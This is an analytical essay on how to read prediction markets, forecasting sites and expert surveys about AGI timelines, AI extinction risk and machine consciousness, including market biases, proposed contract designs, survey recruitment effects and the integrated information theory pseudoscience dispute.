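A contract that pays out if AI kills everyone is worthless to the buyer even if extinction is certain, because nobody would be alive to collect. Its price should therefore be near zero whatever traders believe. Anyone who pays 3 cents for it must have a motive other than the payout, such as making a point or hoping to resell it for more.

Unpaid forecasts have a similar problem. A site can score forecasts of extinction only if people survive, and this selection effect in the scoring gives the best score to those who answered 0%. A forecaster who cares about her score should answer 0% even if she thinks the chance is 30%.

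### What has to happen for AGI to count

Metaculus asks, "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To settle the question, a single software system has to be able to do all of the following:

- Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human using text, images and audio.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic equipment and written instructions.
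- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in many subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt.

By late October 2025, about 1,800 people had answered on Metaculus, with a median date of June 2033 and a range from October 2028 to June 2045. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median was about 2070 in 2020 and was still around 2033 in early 2026.

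Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and its criteria. It had 23 traders and an expected date of 2036. The two groups may agree even if their dates differ, because Manifold gives an average, which a few very late dates can push back, while Metaculus gives a median.

A system could do most office work but be unable to build the model car, so this question would stay open after some people thought AGI had arrived. Another system might meet all four criteria and still be unable to do many jobs. Sarma and colleagues consider the site's criteria easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI. They think the need for a concrete test probably makes market dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

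Even a question about a published number can be unclear. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a market on whether the median in the "next" ESPAI will be above 5%. The median in the 2023 edition was exactly 5%, and traders disagreed about whether that edition counted as the next one. One trader bet against a median above 5% partly because the 2023 edition might settle the question. In March 2026 the market's creator ruled that the 2024 edition would decide it. Until then, the price reflected both traders' forecasts of researchers' opinions and their guesses about which edition the creator meant.

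### Markets against polls of forecasters

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) provides the best comparison of prediction markets and polls. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or state probabilities in a poll, so self-selection into either method cannot explain the results. Participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons.

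Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. But polls of teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined probabilities for systematic bias. Teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions, a stage many AI questions will be at for years.

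Market prices also leave out some of what traders know. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining prices with traders' stated beliefs gave more accurate forecasts than prices alone.

Prices for distant events tend to be too close to 50%. Page and Clemen studied more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former betting exchange.

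| Markets | Events priced at 20 cents that happened | Events priced at 80 cents that happened |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.3% | 87.4% |
| Political | 10.9% | 92.8% |

The bias was stronger when a contract had more than 100 days left. None of these markets lasted two years, so they are weak evidence of how prices behave over decades. The cost of waiting may not be the only cause, since people also tend to overestimate small probabilities.

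Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found the same pattern in 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. For trades at least a month ahead, a price of 70 cents corresponded to a true chance of about 75%. The study's market categories are sports, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment. There seems to be no comparable study of AI questions.

Applying Le's average correction to an AI question priced at 5 cents would lower its probability to about 2%. That could be a mistake for questions about AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and that AI did solve one that year. Those forecasts were not market prices, but lowering them in the same way would have made them less accurate.

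### Who takes part and how much they count

Suppose nine people put the chance of an event at 10% and one person puts it at 60%. Their combined forecast depends on the kind of site they use. For the two markets in the table, we assume that the price is the average belief, weighted by each person's budget.

| Type of site | What gives someone weight | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Real money (Kalshi, Polymarket) | The money they are willing to risk | 55%, if the tenth person has $8,100 to bet and the others have $100 each |
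| Play money (Manifold) | Their balance, which grows when they bet well | 30%, if the tenth person has 3,000 units and the others have 500 each |
| Unpaid forecasts (Metaculus) | Each person counts once, but recent forecasts count more | 10%, the median |

The money in real-money prediction markets is very unevenly distributed. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) covers more than 3.1 million Polymarket accounts, and the top 1% supplied 79.2% of the money. According to the study, people who take financial risks are not necessarily better informed. A rich trader can move a price a lot without ever having made a good forecast. In play-money markets, influence depends more on past success, and these markets have sometimes been as accurate as real-money ones. However, traders who have done well on sport or elections still have more influence on AI questions as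 a result.

Sarma and colleagues suspect that forecasting sites and markets over-represent particular kinds of technologists, but they give no figures. None of the four sites appears to publish how many of its users work at AI companies or belong to AI safety groups. Unlike LEAP, open sites have no list of invitees to compare their users with, so nobody can reweight their forecasts or call them expert opinion.

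Real-money AI markets can also be thin. In November 2026, people had traded about $319,000 on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*. The site listed a 7% chance that the company would be worth $2 trillion to $2.25 trillion when it went public, but that was the midpoint between about 3% and 11%. Betting on that outcome cost 11.1 cents per $1 payout and betting against it cost 96.8 cents, so traders could expect a profit only if they thought the chance was outside that range.

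A thin market is also cheaper to manipulate. Page and Clemen cite a successful attempt on the Iowa Electronic Markets, as well as several experiments in which markets resisted manipulation. *Prediction Markets for Economic Forecasting*, an earlier review, had called markets "impervious to manipulation". Sarma and colleagues worry that people with stakes in AI companies might distort prices to influence the debate about timelines. For example, an investor with $100 million in AI shares might accept a $50,000 loss to get a more favorable headline.

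Some participants are AI systems. A startup founder told Alexander (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026) that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such systems may well make prices more accurate, but their bets don't show what human experts think. Their errors may also be correlated, because they are usually built on a few leading models, such as ChatGPT and Claude.

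### Repairs for questions that markets handle badly

One fix is to bet on short-term indicators instead, such as whether AI will cause a serious accident by 2028. Such a contract pays out soon, but its price doesn't show how much the indicator should change a reader's estimate of the distant event, so she has to judge that herself. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%, and the accident then happens. If she thinks the accident was four times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't, her estimate rises to 17%. If she thinks it was only 1.2 times as likely, it rises to 6%.

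Conditional markets estimate what will happen if another event occurs first, and refund everyone if it doesn't. Policymakers could use them to compare the chance of an AI disaster with and without a new safety law. Their main weakness, as Alexander explains, is that a conditional forecast does not isolate cause and effect.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an alarming AI accident. The law has an 80% chance of passing after an accident and a 10% chance otherwise. Without the law, the chance of a later disaster is 10% after an accident and 1% otherwise, and the law halves both figures. Even perfectly accurate markets would give a 3.5% chance of disaster if the law passes and 1.5% if it doesn't. The law would look dangerous because it is more likely to pass when the danger is already high.

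A market could also pay according to later forecasters' judgments. For example, a contract could pay 1 cent in 2030 for each percentage point of probability that a panel then gives to extinction by 2100. This avoids the long wait and the uncollectable payout, but it is better suited to forecasting expert opinion than to estimating the risk, because it rewards traders for predicting what the panel will say. Someone who is sure that the true chance is 20%, but expects the panel to say 2%, would expect to make money by betting on 2%. The organiser's choice of panel could also matter more than the evidence, since AI experts and superforecasters remained far apart in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

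The last proposal is a loan that the borrower repays only if humanity survives. A sceptic gives a worried person $100 now, and the worried person pays back a larger sum in ten years. At 5% interest, a safe loan would require a repayment of $163. A sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would want at least $181, and a borrower who puts it at 30% would agree to as much as $233. If they settle on $200, the implied chance of extinction is about 19%.

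The loan lets worried people benefit from their bet while they can still spend the money. Its main weakness is that the borrower might not repay even if the world survives, and a lender who fears this will demand the same kind of extra payment as one who fears extinction. The lender could ask the borrower to set aside $200 as security, but then the borrower would have less to spend before extinction than without the loan.

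## Reading expert opinion on machine consciousness

In 2050, people will be able to check forecasts that AI will do most office work by then, but they may never be able to check forecasts that it will be conscious, because there is no agreed test for consciousness, the capacity to have experiences such as seeing red or feeling pain. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that engineers will have built thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

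Cooke's scoring method is little help here. An organiser could test experts on brain anatomy or on how language models work, but she could not show that the people who did well were better judges of whether a machine feels anything.

Expertise on machine consciousness is also unusually hard to separate from opinion. Many consciousness scientists specialise in one theory, and the theories differ on whether machines could be conscious. In global neuronal workspace theory, as The New York Times (2025) describes it, people consciously experience something when regions at the front of the brain broadcast it across the whole brain. If broadcasting is enough for consciousness, a computer might be conscious too. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with, roughly, the information a system has as a whole beyond what its parts have. Its supporters argue that an ordinary computer could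 imitate a person perfectly without being conscious, because its circuits are connected in the wrong way. Other experts work on AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems can be harmed. This field probably attracts people who already think machines could feel, much as AI safety attracts people who are already worried about AI.

### The digital minds survey

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about digital minds, their term for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants were 18 digital minds researchers; 18 specialists in AI research and policy; 7 professional forecasters; 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics; and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

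Caviola and Saad found their survey respondents through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and by approaching people who had written about consciousness and AI welfare. Their methods section does not include the number of people invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate from it. They wanted people who had thought hard about the subject, and they warn that the sample probably over-represents those who consider digital minds plausible or important.

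| Question about digital minds | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Possible in principle | 90% |
| Created at some point | 73% |
| Created by 2025 | 4.5% |
| Created by 2030 | 20% |
| Created by 2040 | 40% |
| Created by 2050 | 50% |
| Created by 2100 | 65% |

The answers about dates mix beliefs about consciousness with beliefs about other things. The obstacle participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe that would stop anyone from building digital minds. Someone who is sure that AI will be conscious by 2100 unless there is a catastrophe, and who puts the chance of one at 30%, would answer 70%. Someone who expects no catastrophe but has some doubt that machines can feel could also answer 70%.

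The groups behind the 40% figure for 2040 also differed widely. The median was 50.5% among digital minds researchers, 50% among AI specialists, 35% among the academics and 15% among the forecasters. Weighting these medians by headcount gives an average of about 41%. If Caviola and Saad had recruited 18 forecasters and 7 digital minds researchers, and the medians had stayed the same, that average would have been 35%. Seven forecasters are too few to represent their profession, but the differences between groups show how much the result depends on who was recruited.

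Since nobody could score the forecasts, Caviola and Saad based part of the participants' pay on how well they predicted other people's answers. On average, the AI specialists expected their own group's median for 2040 to be 32%, but it was 50%. One explanation Caviola and Saad consider is that the survey attracted people who expect digital minds sooner than their colleagues. If the specialists know their field well, the 18-point gap is a rough measure of how unusual the participants were. But the gap could also mean that people with short timelines keep quiet about them at work, so their colleagues underestimate how common such views are.

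Caviola and Saad write that their results suggest "a non-negligible probability that digital minds have already been created". The 4.5% median shows only that a typical participant thought so.

### Groups recruited in other ways

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They picked the researchers at random from authors at the same five conferences and journal that ESPAI used. As with ESPAI, the invitation said only that the survey was related to AI, and respondents got $50, so an interest in consciousness could hardly have affected who opened the survey.

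In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers report a much broader survey that asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 philosophical questions, including a related one. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, in six English-speaking countries the survey targeted the regular faculty of philosophy departments with at least four members, a group that included ethicists and historians of philosophy as well as specialists in the mind.

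*An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, by Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, reports a survey of consciousness scientists at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the field's main scientific association. They analysed answers from 166 attendees who said they studied consciousness, about 39% of whom were graduate students.

| Group | Who answered | Question | Result |
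|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | 6.2% of the 9,407 who received the email started; 5.3% finished | Probability that AI systems with subjective experience exist by a given date | Medians: 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 |
| American adults, 2024 | Paid online participants, matched to the population on four traits | The same | Medians: 5% in 2024, 30% by 2034, 60% by 2100 |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,785 took part in the survey | "For which groups are some members conscious?" | Current AI systems 3.4%; future AI systems 39.2% |
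| Consciousness scientists, 2018–2019 | About 37% of attendees in 2018 and 16% in 2019 | Whether machines could have consciousness | 67.1% "definitely" or "probably" yes |

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the philosophers' figure for current systems and adds that 82.4% rejected or leaned against the idea that these systems are conscious. The figure for future systems comes from a Metaculus question posted by Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*. Forecasters expected 52.7% of philosophers to say yes. They were wrong, and they could find that out because they were forecasting philosophers' opinions.

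The AI researchers' median for 2100 was slightly higher than the 65% among Caviola and Saad's participants. This is some evidence that recruiting through digital minds groups did not produce the high figures, though the comparison is rough because Caviola and Saad counted only minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's, and included simulated brains. But the American public gave a similar figure, 60%. If all three groups give similar answers, specialist knowledge may be adding very little.

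### Possible, present and predicted

Someone can consistently think there is a 90% chance that machines could be conscious in principle, a 1% chance that some are conscious now, and a 50% chance that some will be in 2050. The first claim is about the nature of minds, the second is about particular systems, and the third also depends on how technology develops.

Reports often confuse the claim that machines could be conscious with the claim that they are or will be. Francken and colleagues say they asked whether machines could have consciousness, but then write that two-thirds of respondents believe "this is or will be the case". Someone who thinks conscious machines are possible but will never be built would have answered yes to the question while rejecting the paraphrase. The exact figure, 67.1%, is also below the 75% that Francken and colleagues required for a consensus.

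Shares of people and probabilities are just as easy to confuse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* puts the 3.4% of philosophers beside the AI researchers' median of 1%, but the first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability estimate. Suppose 100 philosophers each think there is a 40% chance that future AI will be conscious. If asked for a probability, they would all answer 40%, but if asked to accept or reject the claim, they might all decline to accept it. The choice of average also matters, since the mean among AI researchers was 12.5%, because a minority gave much higher answers.

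Both surveys give 2050 as the year by which digital minds, or AI systems with subjective experience, have a 50% chance of existing. That date needs care because respondents to the survey by Dreksler and colleagues had to name the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and could not answer "never". AI researchers put the chance that AI will never have subjective experience at 29% on average. Anyone who puts that chance above 10% cannot truthfully name a year for 90%, yet the median year given for 90% was 2100. Researchers asked directly about the probability by 2100 put it at 70%.

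Answers about "current" AI apply only to the systems that existed when people responded. The philosophers rejected consciousness in the AI of 2020, two years before ChatGPT. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a newer survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about infants, in which 6% of respondents selected current AI systems as having some conscious members and 39% selected future ones. The newer survey had no "I don't know" option, so an empty box could mean either doubt or a confident no. In the 2020 survey, about 14% of philosophers leaned neither towards nor against consciousness in current AI.

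The most striking headline is the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious? Most people say yes*. It seems to contradict the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, in which American adults put the chance at 5%. A gap that large is a reason to check the surveys' wording. If a survey counts everyone who thinks a chatbot might have some degree of experience, a person who puts the chance at 5% is counted as a "yes".

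### A letter against a theory

In 2023, 124 scholars signed a letter to try to settle the standing of integrated information theory. That June, a team of neuroscientists had presented an experiment on 267 volunteers that tested the theory against global neuronal workspace theory, and press coverage followed. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported that the letter, posted on 15 September, said integrated information theory should be labelled pseudoscience.

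Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) reproduces the main arguments. The signatories wrote that the experiment tested only predictions with no logical link to the theory's core. They objected to the theory's implication that an inactive grid of logic gates is conscious, possibly more so than a human, and to the press calling it a leading theory. They also feared the theory's influence on decisions about coma patients, abortion and the regulation of AI.

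A survey can help establish whether a theory is "leading", because that is a question about opinion. Francken and colleagues surveyed consciousness scientists and found that 45% considered integrated information theory promising. Three other theories scored higher, at 54% to 61%, and six scored lower. Whether a theory is testable is a different kind of question, because 124 people can agree on the answer and still be wrong.

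The signatures also don't show how the field was divided because, as with other open letters, nobody counted the people who declined to sign. An anonymous online poll later asked researchers who had published on theories of consciousness how far they agreed with the letter. Of the 60 who answered, 8% agreed fully, 20% did not agree at all, and the rest agreed in part. Sixty volunteers are weak evidence, but their answers suggest that partial agreement was common, and a signature can't record it.

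The signatories were also not neutral between theories. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter, has his own theory of consciousness and had given the experiment a negative review for *Nature*. One reader commented on Daily Nous that philosophers who signed, such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, would reject any theory that treats subjective experience as real in the usual philosophical sense, though another reader disputed that description. Neither point makes the letter's arguments wrong, but both make the number of signatories weaker evidence for them.

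Some people who replied had doubts about the theory themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers thought it had many problems, but he compared the word "pseudoscience" to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute" and feared that policymakers would conclude that all consciousness research was bogus. In *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that such debates are not "things to be decided by a big panel of experts". The philosopher Tim Bayne called the letter unprecedented and warned of lasting damage in *Nobody knows how consciousness works* (The Conversation).

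The two sides continued their dispute in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, the critics, now writing as IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025), argued that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. This went further than the letter, which had applied the label only until the theory as a whole became testable. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the attacks exposed a crisis in the dominant view, which explains consciousness by the computations a system performs. In a separate commentary, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge and considered what the field could learn from the dispute.

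This exchange was more useful than the letter because each side had to give reasons that the other could answer. The experiment, which *Nature* finally published that April, was also more useful than the letter. Both theories had made some correct predictions and some wrong ones, although Lau told The New York Times that he saw no sign that the results had affected the theories.

The same few people appear repeatedly in this literature. Lau also co-wrote *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (Michel, Fleming and colleagues, 2018) with nine others. Anil Seth worked on both the survey by Francken and colleagues and the 2025 commentary. Chalmers helped run three of the surveys described above, and Lucius Caviola helped run two. Because the field is so small, two surveys that agree may not come from unconnected teams.

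### How the mix of schools sets the total

Suppose a survey asks whether an AI system running on ordinary computer chips could be conscious. One school of experts thinks the right computations are enough, and 70% of its members say yes. The other thinks the machine's physical structure matters, and 10% of its members say yes.

| Panel | Share who say yes |
|---|---|
| 50% computation school, 50% structure school | 40% |
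| 80% computation school, 20% structure school | 58% |

As with the security specialists and biologists, the headline result depends on the mix of experts on the panel. A majority says yes whenever the computation school makes up more than two-thirds of the panel. An organiser who ran the first panel one year and the second the next would report an 18-point rise in belief, although nobody had changed their mind.

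No one can say which mix of schools is right. A panel that matched the field would represent its opinion accurately, but the size of each school depends on funding, jobs and fashion as well as evidence. Separate figures for each school, 70% and 10%, don't change with the mix, and they show the reader that the disagreement is about theories of consciousness.

Real experts are harder to sort than those in the example. In the survey by Francken and colleagues, only 10% of respondents considered exactly one theory promising, while 61% chose between three and nine. Their theoretical views also predicted their answers about machines less well than in the example. The strongest predictor was the belief that biology and physics could fully explain consciousness, and its correlation of 0.28 with those answers accounts for about 8% of the variation. However, the survey's questions were broad and did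 not mention ordinary computer chips.

An organiser can avoid sorting people by asking everyone the same conditional questions. Suppose both schools agree that the system has an 80% chance of being conscious if the computation theory is right and a 5% chance if the structure theory is right. Members of the first school give the computation theory an 80% chance, so their overall estimate is 65%. Members of the second give it 10%, so theirs is 12.5%. The estimates differ only because the schools disagree about which theory is true. A reader who considers the two theories equally likely, and ignores all others, can combine the shared answers into an estimate of 42.5%, which doesn't depend on how many members of each school replied.

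### Whether such surveys should guide precaution

Some researchers argue that if there is a realistic chance that an AI system has experiences, its makers should take steps to protect it. On that view, an inaccurate survey can still be useful. One participant in Caviola and Saad's survey used 0.1% as a lower bound for the chance of digital minds by 2030, a figure that a paper by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long had defended as conservative. The survey's median for 2030 was 20%. Even if selection had inflated that a hundredfold, the corrected figure would be 0.2%, which is still above the lower bound.

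This offers limited reassurance because the error could exceed a factor of a hundred. If consciousness requires living tissue, the right figure for any ordinary computer is zero, and everyone who gave a higher figure made the same mistake. The lower bound came from an argument that readers can examine, and the survey adds little to it.

Precaution also carries risks on both sides. Dreksler and colleagues note that attributing experience to AI systems that lack it could lead to misplaced attachment and misdirected resources, while failing to recognize it in systems that have it could lead to neglect. Caviola and Saad also worry that protecting AI could come at the expense of people. A policy of erring on the safe side needs some idea of how likely each mistake is, which a biased survey cannot provide.

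These surveys do measure more than who was invited. Dreksler and colleagues did not recruit people for their interest in consciousness, and still found a median of 70% for 2100. But they list respondents' limited prior thought about the subject among the reasons for caution about their results. No sampling method can avoid both self-selection and limited knowledge, because people who have studied machine consciousness mostly chose to.

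The surveys are good enough to show that many people in several fields take the possibility of conscious AI seriously, and that few of those surveyed thought it already existed. That can justify cheap steps, such as research into warning signs, but not expensive ones that depend on whether the chance is 2% or 20%. General support for caution also does not necessarily show concern for machines. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 68% of AI researchers wanted developers to begin implementing safeguards now, but the question did not specify whom the safeguards should protect. The median researcher in the same group said they would need to be 65% confident that an AI system had experiences before giving it any moral consideration.

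*Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) distinguishes the assumption that best fits the evidence from one that researchers adopt because it is useful for their work, and warns that promoting the second can confuse people about the state of the field. A regulator can likewise treat a system as possibly conscious without announcing that experts believe it is. She could ask each school of thought which features would make a system a serious candidate for consciousness, then ask engineers which of those features a new model has, and the engineers' answers, at least, can be checked.
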